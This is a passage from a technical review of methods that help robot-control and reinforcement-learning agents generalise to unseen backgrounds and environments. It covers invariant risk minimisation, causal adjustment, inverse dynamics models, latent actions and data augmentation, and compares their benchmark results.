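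Zhang and colleagues tested MISA on images from Cheetah Run, a simulated running robot, with two random background colours in training and two others in testing. Over ten runs, MISA predicted the new environments better than the same method trained on one colour, a single model trained on the pooled data, and invariant risk minimisation, which they found very sensitive to tuning. In another test, networks learned to imitate an expert from two camera angles and then predicted its actions from a third. MISA's error grew during training, but more slowly than the alternatives' error did.

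The only test in which an agent had to act used numerical observations, not images. The agent had to swing up a pole, and its observation included an extra reading equal to one of the true state variables multiplied by 1 and 2 in the training environments and by 3 in the test. The researchers added noise to the true variable so that the agent would be more likely to rely on the extra reading. MISA had a much smaller generalisation gap than soft actor-critic trained on the pooled data. Han and colleagues later tested MISA on goal-conditioned control from images, where it did worse than plain Skew-Fit in all four tasks.

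### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed a more general method in 2019, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It looks for a representation on which the same final predictor is the best choice in every training environment. Since this is hard to optimise directly, researchers use an approximation:

min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² at w = 1 ].

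Φ is now the whole network, including its prediction, and Rᵉ is its average error in environment e. The gradient measures whether multiplying the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the network is not the best predictor there, and the training loss adds a penalty with weight λ.

Suppose an agent must estimate a velocity v, with mean 0 and variance 1, from two readings. Reading A is v plus noise with variance 3 in every environment. Reading B has no noise, but it equals v in environment 1, 2v in environment 2, and −v in the new environment. The table gives the mean squared error of three predictions and the penalty before multiplying by λ.

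| Prediction | Error, environment 1 | Error, environment 2 | Penalty | Error, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25A (best without B) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.03A + 0.58B (ordinary training) | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 2.40 |
| −0.25A + 0.5B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 3.25 |

Ordinary training relies on B and fails when B changes sign. A large λ rules this solution out. But −0.25A + 0.5B also has no penalty, and its average training error is 0.50, compared with 0.75 for the prediction that uses only A. IRM therefore prefers it, although it does worse in the new environment than ordinary training. (One other combination ties with it, and that one uses B too.)

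Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) proved in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical form of IRM can miss the invariance even on very simple problems modelled on the examples that motivated it, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training. They also found this form of IRM extremely fragile when it estimates the errors from limited samples.

### How many environments IRM needs

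*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a classification model with invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and d_e environmental features, whose relation to the label changes. The learner has unlimited data from each training environment. If the observation is a linear function of the features, IRM uses only the invariant features when there are more than d_e training environments, apart from degenerate cases. With d_e or fewer environments, and no redundancy among them, IRM's best solution also uses environmental features and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

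IRM can keep spurious features because unstable features can add up to a stable one. Take two environments and two environmental features with the same amount of noise. In environment 1, the first feature averages 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, while the second is pure noise. In environment 2, they swap roles. Neither feature is reliable, but their sum relates to the label in the same way in both environments, so IRM does not rule it out. If both features change sign in a new environment, the sum predicts the wrong label. Each additional environment rules out one such combination, so a background with 1,000 independent features requires 1,001 environments, whereas Han and colleagues trained their robot arm in three.

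With nonlinear networks, more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that behaves like the ideal invariant predictor near the training data and like an ordinarily trained classifier everywhere else. With 100 environmental features and one definition of "near", it departs from the ideal on at most about 4 in a million training examples, so its IRM penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment where the environmental features' correlation with the label is reversed, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. This proves that the IRM objective allows such a classifier, though not that training would find it. The brightness encoder from the earlier section has the same defect, since it is also invariant in training but wrong on the white table. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments are varied enough to exclude such solutions,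 ordinary training should do just as well as IRM.

IRM is also poorly matched to the pushing task. It penalises features whose relation to the outcome changes between training environments, so it addresses background reliance. A new table texture is more likely to cause representation shift, and IRM's penalty uses only training images, so it does not constrain the model's response to the new texture.

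### Does it beat ordinary training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to develop IRM, extended their comparison of methods for the version published in 2021. They trained 58,000 networks with 14 algorithms, including empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data. The best algorithm, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, reached an average accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 66.6% for ERM. No algorithm's improvement over ERM was statistically significant. By comparison, replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one added 3.7 points.

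IRM's results depended on how the researchers chose its settings. In Colored MNIST, which IRM's inventors designed to demonstrate it, a handwritten digit's colour predicts its label in training but is misleading in one of the test domains.

| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | Seven datasets, ERM | Seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 51.5% | 52.0% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
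| One training domain at a time | 36.7% | 40.3% | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Images from the test domain | 57.8% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 66.9% |

IRM has a clear lead on Colored MNIST only when researchers choose its settings with data from the test domain, which is not allowed in domain generalisation. This is probably because a network that uses colour scores better on held-out training images, so the usual way of choosing settings favours the networks that IRM is supposed to prevent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that such a negative result holds only for the datasets and choices they tested.

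Recent comparisons in other fields mostly agree. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training objective that significantly beat ERM in either of its two test settings, and in one of them several did significantly worse. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound and other signals. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM and that none wins consistently. Some of their results show larger gains, such as in diagnosing motor faults, where the best method reached 78.2% against 69.9% for ERM. That method uses extra self-supervised tasks, however, and a method that trains features to be indistinguishable across domains reached only 70.9%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) also cites a theoretical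 result from 2024 that, under common assumptions, no method can fundamentally outperform ERM.

The exceptions come from studies that build the environments around a known shortcut. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted misleading cues in text. In one version, an inserted word agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in none of the test examples. When the shortcut failed, IRM beat ERM in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate when the shortcut still worked. They trained only a linear layer on a frozen language model, so the risks that Rosenfeld and colleagues identified for nonlinear networks hardly arose.

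The choice of training environments matters even when the shortcut stays the same. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports 17.1% accuracy for ERM and 66.8% for IRM on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST with the usual two training environments. IRM reached 72.2% with two environments that differed more in how colour related to the label. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a worst-case risk over possible colour assignments of about 0.65 for IRM and 0.95 for ERM on a version of the same dataset, so IRM's predictor is more robust but still poor.

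These findings are consistent if IRM works when the training environments vary the strength of a shortcut and adds little otherwise. In the first version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets where the domain changes how images relate to labels. In the others, the domain changes how the images look but probably carries no information about that relation. Table textures are the second kind of change, so IRM's successes on planted shortcuts are weak evidence that it would help the arm.

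Lopez-Paz (2026) still defends the underlying idea in *Against All Likelihood*. He argues that we should judge whether a statement is true by whether it holds across relevant changes of environment, not by how probable it is under one distribution. This argument for invariance as a goal is compatible with the evidence that IRM is a weak way of achieving it.

### DSAP: hidden causes of both state and goal

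Wang, Zhao and colleagues brought causal methods back to goal-conditioned agents with *DSAP* (AAAI 2026). They attribute failures in new environments partly to confounders, hidden factors that influence both the state and the goal. For example, when a robot arm that learned to lift cubes is given a sphere, the new shape changes both what the arm encounters and what a successful lift looks like.

In their causal graph, the hidden factor z points to the state s and the goal g, and the goal points to the action a. This creates a "backdoor" path, s ← z → g → a, which can make state and action correlate for reasons other than the state's effect on the action. The standard remedy, backdoor adjustment, averages over the hidden factor:

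P(a | do(s)) = Σ_z P(a | s, z) · P(z).

The notation do(s) means setting the state instead of observing it. Suppose an arm opens its gripper wide for cubes and narrowly for spheres. Half of all objects are cubes, but 90% of the objects on the left of the table are cubes. When an object is observed on the left, the gripper opens wide 90% of the time. The adjusted probability is 50%, because placing an object on the left does not change its shape.

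The agent can't observe z, so DSAP uses a learned causal graph in its place. The graph shows which parts of the current state, together with the action, affect each part of the next state. A network learns the graph from recorded steps by predicting the next state with as few connections as possible. A second network passes the current state through the graph to produce a simplified state, which DSAP averages over several sampled graphs. The policy receives the simplified state, the graph and the goal, and DSAP averages its actions over the sampled graphs too. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the correct graph, the simplified state keeps all the information about the causal ancestors of the reward, the same set that Zhang and colleagues' algorithm looks for.

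Confounding may not be the right diagnosis. In the diagram, z affects the action only through the state and the goal, so it has no further influence once both are known, and the policy receives information about both. The real danger may be that the agent can learn to ignore the goal it receives, as in the earlier example where the goal was always "left" on the oak table.

The main tests used a simulated robot arm. In Lift, the researchers replaced the cube with a sphere. In Wipe, they increased the table's friction. In Stack, they changed the shape and colour of the two blocks and added a third that the arm could not move. The table gives average success rates under these shifts over ten runs. GRADER and ICIN are earlier causal methods, and ICIN receives the true causal graph.

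| Method | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAP | 94.6% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| GRADER | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.9% |
| ICIN | 90.1% | 78.4% | 61.5% |
| DBC (bisimulation) | 61.2% | 51.7% | 42.8% |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 23.8% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4% | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| DSAP without the simplified state | 69.6% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

DSAP has the highest average in every task, but results for the three causal methods varied by 7 to 14 points between runs, so its leads of 4.5 points over ICIN in Lift and 3 points over GRADER in Stack could be due to chance. Only its 15-point lead in Wipe is clear. Wang and colleagues attribute SAC's low scores to the sparse rewards, so those scores are weak evidence about the effect of the shifts. The correct graph helps, but DSAP with a wrong one still beat every other method except GRADER in Stack.

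Wipe is also the task whose shift least resembles a new background, because it changes friction. Friction is part of the dynamics, which stay the same in every environment of a goal-conditioned Block MDP. A sphere and a cube also have different dynamics. Only the new colours in Stack, and the extra block if it stays out of the way, resemble spurious factors.

DSAP also assumes that the state is already divided into separate components, such as the position of each object. Wang and colleagues call this the method's key limitation and suggest that vision-language models could one day divide up a scene. An agent that sees only raw images has to separate the puck from the table before it can build a causal graph, and the experiments did not test that step.

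## Can temporal distance or action prediction separate the state from the background?

Researchers have proposed two ways to separate the puck from the table without a task reward. One describes a goal by the number of steps needed to reach it from every other state. The other trains the encoder to predict the agent's actions. The table's texture does not change the number of steps or the effect of a push, so both methods should in principle discard it.

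### Describing a goal by its distance from every state

Park and colleagues measure how far a state s is from a goal g by the temporal distance,

d\*(s, g) = log_γ V\*(s, g),

where V\* is the best achievable value when the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If each action has only one possible outcome, this is the number of steps on the shortest route. The dual representation of a goal is the function that gives its temporal distance from every state. In a small task, this function is just a list. For the puck that lies at one of five positions in a row, three of the lists are:

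| Goal | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Position 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Position 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Park and colleagues prove two properties. The first is sufficiency, which means that an agent can act optimally if it knows the current state and the goal's list. For each action, the agent looks up the distance d from each possible next state to the goal, converts it to a value γ^d, and averages these values over the possible next states. The action with the highest average is optimal.

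The second is noise invariance, which means that two photographs of the same state have the same list. In the Block MDP, whether the agent has reached a goal depends only on the hidden states, so photographs of the same puck position on an oak table and a white table define the same reward, and therefore the same optimal values and distances. Different states have different lists, because the distance is 0 only from the goal. The exact dual representation is thus perfectly aligned over goals, even for photographs of tables the agent has never seen.

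### What the learned version loses

For images, the exact list would need an entry for every possible image, and nobody knows the true distances. Park and colleagues instead train a value function of the form

V(s, g) = ψ(s) · φ(g),

the inner product of a state vector and a goal vector, and give the policy φ(g) in place of the goal. In most of their tests φ(g) has 256 numbers. Inner products of this kind can approximate any continuous function of s and g if the vectors are long enough. The training algorithm, goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning, uses recorded data and estimates the value of the best actions in it.

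The noise-invariance theorem does not apply to φ. In the toy reaching task with five pixels, suppose the network locates the gripper by picking the brightest pixel. It can then fit every distance exactly on the three training tables. But it maps a goal photograph from the white table with the gripper at position 5 to the vector for position 1. The learned distances to this goal from the five positions are then 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the true distances are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

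Training may even separate photographs that the theorem treats as identical. The theorem assumes a reward that compares hidden states. The agent can't observe those, so the reward used in practice marks success only when the current observation equals the goal observation. If each recorded attempt shows a single table, no attempt on the white table reaches a photograph of the oak table. In the data, the oak goal then appears unreachable from the white table, however close the puck is to the right place.

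The theorem also covers only the goal. The policy receives the current image through an ordinary encoder, whose output a new table can still disturb.

### Results on OGBench

Park and colleagues tested the method on OGBench, a set of goal-reaching tasks in which agents learn from recorded data without further practice. On 13 tasks where agents receive the true state as numbers, they combined each goal representation with three learning algorithms. Dual representations raised average success from 34% to 41%, from 33% to 39%, and from 20% to 23%, compared with using the goal directly. (One earlier representation also reached 23% with the third algorithm.)

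These tasks have no backgrounds, so the gains can't come from ignoring them. A test on a light-switching puzzle suggests that representing information in a form that reflects the route to the goal helps in itself. Agents learned faster when they were given computed, exact distances from 64 sampled boards, even though these distances preserved all the information about the board.

The seven image-based tasks gave mixed results. The table shows success rates.

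| Task | Raw goal image | Best of four earlier representations | Dual representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 66% | 48% | 78% |
| Large maze | 26% | 13% | 40% |
| One cube | 53% | 39% | 58% |
| Two cubes | 9% | 3% | 9% |
| Scene with several objects | 25% | 15% | 26% |
| Button puzzle, 3 × 3 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 4 | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Dual representations clearly beat raw images in the two mazes, but raw images did better on average across all seven tasks (38% against 30%). Park and colleagues attribute the failure on the puzzles to how the agent combines its two images. The raw-image agent stacks the current and goal images and passes them through one network (early fusion), which can compare the same button in both. An agent with a goal representation has to encode the goal separately (late fusion). When they made the raw-image agent use late fusion too, its success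 fell to 0% on both puzzles, which supports their explanation. They suggest letting the goal's representation depend on the current state. PA-SkewFit also encodes the two images separately, so it may have the same weakness in tasks that require detailed comparison.

The researchers added Gaussian noise to the goals in three environments at test time, and dual representations were more robust to it than the original goals. The goals in these environments appear to be lists of numbers, so noise moves the goal slightly, whereas a new background changes its appearance without moving it. None of the experiments tested an unfamiliar background.

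### Predicting the agent's own actions

An inverse dynamics model receives the vectors of two images and predicts the action the agent took between them. If the puck moved right, the agent probably pushed right, whatever the background video showed. An encoder trained this way has to represent the puck but not the video.

Efroni and colleagues based their algorithm for the exogenous Block MDP on this idea. The agent runs one of a stored set of action sequences, extended by one action, and a classifier predicts from the final image which sequence the agent ran. If the classifier can't tell two sequences apart, they lead to the same state, and the algorithm drops one of them. Each remaining sequence then stands for one state. Like aligned sampling, the algorithm requires every episode to start in the same state and actions to have nearly certain outcomes.

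AC-State, which Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, needs no resets. It trains an encoder φ and a classifier f to minimise

average of −log f(aₜ | φ(xₜ), φ(xₜ₊ₖ), k),

where k varies from 1 to some maximum K. The classifier predicts the *first* action on the way from one image to the other. An encoder that also recorded the video could reach the same minimum, so AC-State chooses the one with the fewest distinct outputs. In practice, a bottleneck that limits the encoder to a set of discrete codes approximates this choice.

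An encoder trained to predict actions from only one step ahead can merge states that the agent needs to tell apart. Suppose it gives the five puck positions the codes A, B, C, A and B. A push to the right changes A to B, B to C, or C to A, and a push to the left does the reverse. At the ends of the row the puck stays put, so a left push leaves the code at A and a right push leaves it at B. Each pair of consecutive codes determines the push, so the one-step loss is as low as it can be. But positions 1 and 4 share a code, so the agent can't tell a goal at one from a goal at the other.

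The error shows up over two steps. From position 2, two pushes to the right lead to position 4, while two pushes to the left lead to position 1 because the second left push has no effect. The encoder therefore has to distinguish positions 1 and 4 to predict the first push.

Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a robot arm with changing light and background, in a maze with other moving agents, and in a simulated house. AC-State recovered the controllable states almost exactly, often after only a few thousand steps.

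### What the guarantees require

Lamb and colleagues claimed that K need only match the diameter D, the largest number of steps the shortest route between any two states can take. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found counterexamples in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*. In one, the agent has a choice only in state W, where it can go to X or Z. X always leads to Y, and both Y and Z always lead back to W. The diameter is 3, but four is the smallest number of steps after which an agent starting in W could be in either Y or Z. With K = 3, AC-State therefore merges Y and Z. Levine and colleagues prove that K = 2D² + D, which is 21 here, is always enough unless the dynamics are periodic.

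When the dynamics are periodic, AC-State may merge distinct states whatever the value of K. Suppose an agent at the start chooses a left or right loop and makes two stops before returning, so that it is at the start exactly every third step. Either stop on the left loop shows that the agent chose left, so predicting the action never requires telling the two stops apart. AC-State merges them, so its codes no longer show whether the next step leads back to the start.

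The proposed remedy, ACDF, adds a self-prediction loss on the codes. This loss penalises merging the stops, because the merged stops have two possible successors. Levine and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and a large enough K, any encoder that minimises the combined loss represents the controllable state correctly.

*Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP Using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) presented STEEL, an algorithm with a guarantee for limited data from a single continuous run. The agent repeats a fixed sequence of actions. Because each action has a certain outcome in the controllable state, that state eventually repeats in a cycle, which returns the agent to the same states without a reset. Between samples, the agent waits for the background to mix, meaning that it becomes nearly independent of what it was before. The number of steps STEEL needs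 grows polynomially with the number of controllable states and at most linearly with the mixing time, but doesn't depend on the number of possible images. The researchers tested it on two toy problems.

STEEL requires a finite number of controllable states, deterministic transitions, and known upper bounds on the number of states and the background's mixing time. The mixing-time condition fails if there are several tables but the arm always stays at the same one, because an arm at an oak table will never produce images of a white one. If we count only oak images, the condition holds, but the guarantee then covers only oak. The guarantees for AC-State and ACDF likewise cover only images from the process that produced the training data.

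### Continuous states and objects the agent moves indirectly

Real robots have continuous positions and velocities, which the finite-state theorems don't cover. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) acknowledges this and treats action prediction as a useful bias without a guarantee. Its model combines a one-step inverse loss with self-prediction. In a simple world of moving dots, the encoder represented the dots controlled by the actions but ignored a dot that moved at random. Ignoring that dot lowers the training loss, because its position doesn't help predict the action and is hard to predict.

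The model could also be used to plan towards goal images. On a cube-moving task from OGBench, it succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 59% for the same architecture with a different safeguard against constant encoders. On three two-dimensional tasks, the two models performed about equally well.

However, the encoder kept less information about an object that the agent could move only by touching it. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, Ivashkov and colleagues trained small networks to read the true state from the encoder's vector. The networks recovered the agent's position almost perfectly, but explained only 88% of the variation in the block's orientation, compared with 99% under the alternative safeguard.

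The same problem can arise in the pushing task. Its actions set the gripper's velocity, so two images of the gripper are enough to predict the action, and the encoder can minimize a one-step inverse loss without recording the puck. An inverse loss over several steps can help, because the gripper may reach the same place by two routes, only one of which moves the puck. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) reports perfect success on a cart-and-pole task with all three controllers it tested when training combined one-step and multi-step prediction. *CF-JEPA* (2026) instead uses the inverse loss to divide the vector into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, and reports better robustness than with the standard loss.

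### Distractors that move with the action

Action prediction discards the background only if the background carries no information about the action. In the earlier example, the agent pushes left when a lamp is on and right when it is off. The lamp predicts the action perfectly, so training an inverse model favors keeping it in the representation.

In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) measured the effect on simulated robots that receive lists of numbers. They added 50 distractors to the six true readings of a reaching task, some of which imitated the statistics of real readings or drifted as the episode progressed. They then used a multi-step inverse model to choose the six readings most useful for predicting actions. Two of the six were distractors, and an agent trained on this selection scored 28, compared with 925 for one that received only the true readings.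 Liu and colleagues blame the two distractors, but the selection must also have left out two true readings, which may have lowered the score more.

In another test, a hidden process influenced both the actions and 12 distractors. The inverse model's accuracy in choosing the right readings fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it included 3.4 of the 12 distractors on average.

Their alternative, interventional boundary discovery, chooses actions at random. The agent records 80 runs with a simple probing policy and 80 with random actions. For each reading, a statistical test compares how much it changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps in the two sets. A reading that the actions can't affect should change equally in both. The method's accuracy stayed at about 0.95 with the hidden process, and the readings it selected led to a score of 929 on the reaching task. The method needs a robot that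 can safely act at random and readings that each describe one thing, which single pixels don't. For images, Liu and colleagues suggest applying the test to an encoder's outputs.

### Learning from video without action labels

Most video has no record of actions, so latent action learning tries to infer them. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short vector, the latent action, and another predicts the second frame from the first frame and that vector. If only the robot moves, the latent action should describe its movement.

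When the background moves, the second network can't predict the next background from the first frame, so the latent action has to supply it. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove for linear models that if the background varies in every direction, the latent action in every optimal solution depends on the next background. They found the same problem in a trained model for robot video. When they replaced the robot in the second frame with a different one, the model's prediction resembled the replacement, although the first frame still showed the original.

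Lee and colleagues analyse one remedy: training on the same movement seen against two backgrounds, using one version's latent action to predict the other version's next frame. Aligned sampling would supply such pairs. Another remedy is to restrict the prediction loss to the robot's pixels. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) does this with an existing image-segmentation model. On four simulated robots, distractors cut the return of the standard method, LAPO, from 24% to 8% of an expert's. With the restricted loss, the return under distractors was 36%. For the pushing task, the mask would have to include the puck as well as the arm, or the loss would not directly train the model to represent where the puck goes.

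A small number of action labels also helps. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained on recordings with background videos, a shaking camera and changing robot colours. Labels for 2.5% of the data raised performance by a factor of 4.2, to 44% of the level reached by an agent trained on all the labels.

The resulting representation was still far from minimal. When Nikulin and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct the original images from it, the background videos reappeared, whether or not the model had been trained with labels. A multi-step inverse model trained on true actions did discard the backgrounds and the robot's colour, as the theory of AC-State predicts. But on background videos that neither model had seen, it predicted actions less accurately than the latent action model with labels, which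 had kept the background. The inverse model had learned only from the labelled recordings, while the latent action model had also learned from the unlabelled ones and so had seen many more backgrounds.

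## Do augmentation, varied data and pretrained vision work better than enforced invariance?

Nikulin and colleagues' results suggest that training an agent on many different backgrounds may help it more than a loss that removes the background from its representation. The easiest way to add variety is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images but leaves the recorded actions and rewards unchanged.

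### How random changes to an image impose invariance

Suppose a network f should output the number y for image x, and training shows it randomly altered versions τ(x) instead. The average squared error is then

𝔼[(f(τ(x)) − y)²] = (𝔼[f(τ(x))] − y)² + Var[f(τ(x))].

The first term is the error of the average output. The variance term penalises any change in the output when only the look of the image changes, so augmentation is a way of enforcing invariance. Augmentation is also an easier way to get two images of the same state than aligned sampling, which collects them through replays.

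However, the penalty covers only the alterations used in training. The earlier encoder, for example, located the gripper by its brightness and so failed on a white table. Scaling the brightness of every training image or blending each one with plain grey would not expose this mistake, because the gripper would stay the brightest pixel. Inverting the images would expose it. A table of brightness 0.2 would become 0.8 and the gripper would become 0.2, making the gripper darker than the table, as it is on the white table. The encoder would then pick the wrong pixel, and the training loss would rise.

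RAD (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied simple image alterations, such as random crops and colour changes, without modifying the learning algorithm. In Han and colleagues' goal-conditioned tests, adding RAD to Skew-Fit lowered the error in unseen environments by 5% in Reach and Push and 16% in Door, but raised it by 8% in Pickup. Random cropping, the best alteration in those tests, moves the table within the image but doesn't change its texture, so a small gain is unsurprising. The coloured patches in KAGE-Bench helped on most of the tested pairs but hurt performance when the platforms changed colour.

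### Why strong changes destabilise value learning

Handling a new table texture needs stronger alterations. Random overlay blends each training image with an unrelated photograph. Random convolution changes the image's colours and textures with a random filter. But *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Ha and Kim, 2025) notes, with reference to RAD, that naively adding strong alterations gives poor policies.

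In supervised learning, augmenting an image leaves its label y unchanged, but a Q-function's target, r + γQ(x′, a′), depends on the network's own estimate for the next image x′. If training also augments x′, any error this causes in the estimate enters the target.

Suppose overlays lower the network's estimates by 0.1 on average and training does not correct this. Each target is then too low, the estimates fall to match, and the next targets fall further. With γ = 0.99, the estimates end up 0.1 × 0.99/0.01 = 9.9 too low. An overlay can also hide the puck, and then no single output is right for the image.

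SVEA (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) computes the target from the ordinary next image, then trains the network to match that target from both an ordinary and a strongly altered version of the current image. Both versions have the same target, so the variance penalty still applies, but errors caused by the alteration no longer feed back into the target.

### The DeepMind Control generalisation benchmark

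Hansen and Wang's benchmark, also from 2021, became a common test for such methods. Agents train on each task with the default background of the DeepMind Control Suite and are then tested with new colours or video backgrounds. The footage changes little in the easy video setting, while in the hard setting it changes more and the original surroundings disappear.

Each task has one fixed reward, which the simulator computes from the robot's true state. The scores therefore measure how well a policy handles new images, but not what happens when a background also corrupts a goal photograph and the reward based on it. This also applies to all the simulated control results below, up to the robot policies that follow written instructions.

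Self-Predictive Dynamics (SPD, IJCAI 2022) and Dr. G (AAAI 2023), both from the same research group, combine augmentation with losses that enforce invariance. Their preprints came later, in June 2025.

#### Self-Predictive Dynamics

SPD makes two versions of every image. One has only a small random shift, while the other also has a strong alteration, such as random convolution, colour noise or a coloured patch. A discriminator network learns to identify the version from the encoder's vector, and the encoder learns to prevent this. An inverse model predicts the agent's action from two consecutive images, one weakly altered and the other strongly altered. A forward model then uses the predicted action to predict the next image's vector.

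Kim and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps with moving coloured circles in the background, then tested them with videos of car journeys. They also trained agents directly on the videos. The table shows their results averaged over five tasks, with three runs per task.

| Method | Circles in training and test | Circles in training, video in test | Video in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
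| SPD | 602 | 529 | 590 |
| PAD (adapts its encoder during the test) | 453 | 442 | 70 |
| SODA (aligns altered and unaltered images) | 456 | 371 | 124 |
| CURL (contrastive learning) | 478 | 315 | 316 |
| DrQ (random shifts) | 351 | 278 | 93 |
| Soft actor-critic, no augmentation | 173 | 72 | 118 |

SPD kept 88% of its score and DrQ kept 79% when video replaced the circles. Much of SPD's lead on unseen video therefore comes from having learned the tasks better before the switch.

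The last column shows that PAD, SODA and DrQ scored far worse on video after training on video than after training on circles. Realistic variety in training data helps only if the agent can still learn the task, and a busy background can prevent that.

#### Dr. G

Dr. G (Ha, Kim and Kim, 2025, *Dream to Generalize*) builds on Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model, a network that predicts how the encoder's vector will change after each action. Dreamer trains this model partly by reconstructing images, which encourages it to record the background. Dr. G replaces the reconstruction with two contrastive losses, which pull matching vectors together and push others apart. The first matches a shifted image with an overlaid version of the same image, and the second matches the model's predicted vector with the encoding of the image that followed. An inverse model also recovers the actions from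 the predicted vectors.

These are the averages over six tasks for agents that trained on the plain background:

| Method | Easy video | Hard video |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. G | 560 | 509 |
| SODA | 493 | 244 |
| PAD | 360 | 59 |
| CURL | 282 | 59 |
| Soft actor-critic | 116 | 77 |
| Dreamer | 60 | 52 |

Scores in the easy setting, like those on the greyscale videos in Luo and colleagues' benchmark, are a poor guide to how well a method handles harder backgrounds. SODA came close to Dr. G on easy video but scored less than half as much on hard video.

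Ha and colleagues report an average improvement of 117% over earlier methods, but this covers only the 10 of 12 combinations of task and setting where Dr. G scored highest. In the other two it scored 22% and 25% below the best alternative, and including them lowers the average to about 94%. The evidence is also limited to three runs per task.

### VIGOR: consistency in a world model

*VIGOR*, from October 2026, extends this approach to TD-MPC2, an agent that chooses actions by planning. TD-MPC2 encodes the current image as a vector, uses its world model to predict where various action sequences would lead, and carries out the first action of the best one. A new background can therefore shift the initial vector, and the world model then carries that error through every predicted step.

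The first of VIGOR's three parts splits each training batch in half. One half gets small random shifts, and the other gets shifts plus an overlaid photograph of a place, so the agent always has some stable images to learn from.

A dynamics loss then starts the world model d from this mixture of vectors and compares each prediction with the encoding z^w of the real next image, which has only a small shift:

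L_dynamics = ‖d(zₜ, aₜ) − z^w_{t+1}‖².

This is the self-prediction loss described in the section on bisimulation, except that half the predictions start from an overlaid image, so the model has to predict the same future with or without the overlay. In training, the model predicts over three steps, the same number it uses for planning.

The last part, an encoder loss, compares two versions of the same image, where z^s is the encoding of the overlaid one:

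L_encoder = ‖z^s/‖z^s‖ − z^w/‖z^w‖‖².

This loss compares matching images directly, whereas PA-SkewFit's loss compares batch averages. A constant encoder would satisfy both losses, but TD-MPC2 is also trained to predict rewards and values, which discourages that solution.

#### Results and ablations

The tests covered six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, with ten runs each. Agents trained on clean images and then faced seven kinds of distraction, including new colours, lighting, camera positions and background videos. VIGOR averaged 778 on the Control Suite tasks and 132 on Robosuite. The next best method, SRM, which removes random frequency bands from the training images, scored 752 and 92. SVEA scored 726 and 83, and plain TD-MPC2 scored 599 and 40. VIGOR's lead is small on the Control Suite tasks and large on Robosuite, where every method still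 did poorly on some tasks. VIGOR itself averaged only 35 on lifting a cube and 16 on fitting a nut onto a peg.

The ablations used two tasks from each set:

| Version | Control tasks | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 823 | 238 |
| Without the encoder loss | 770 | 211 |
| Without the dynamics loss | 734 | 111 |
| Without either loss | 627 | 79 |
| Small shifts only | 690 | 113 |
| Shift and overlay on every image | 516 | 189 |
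| Overlay on every image, no shifts | 399 | 149 |

Overlaying every image cut the score on the control tasks by about half. The standard deviation of the scores was about as large as their mean, which suggests that some runs hardly learned.

The version without either loss was trained with overlays in half of each batch, yet it did worse on both sets of tasks than the version trained with only small shifts. Strong augmentation helped this agent only when combined with a loss that enforced invariance, and neither the augmentation nor the loss would have produced the result alone.

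#### Background video

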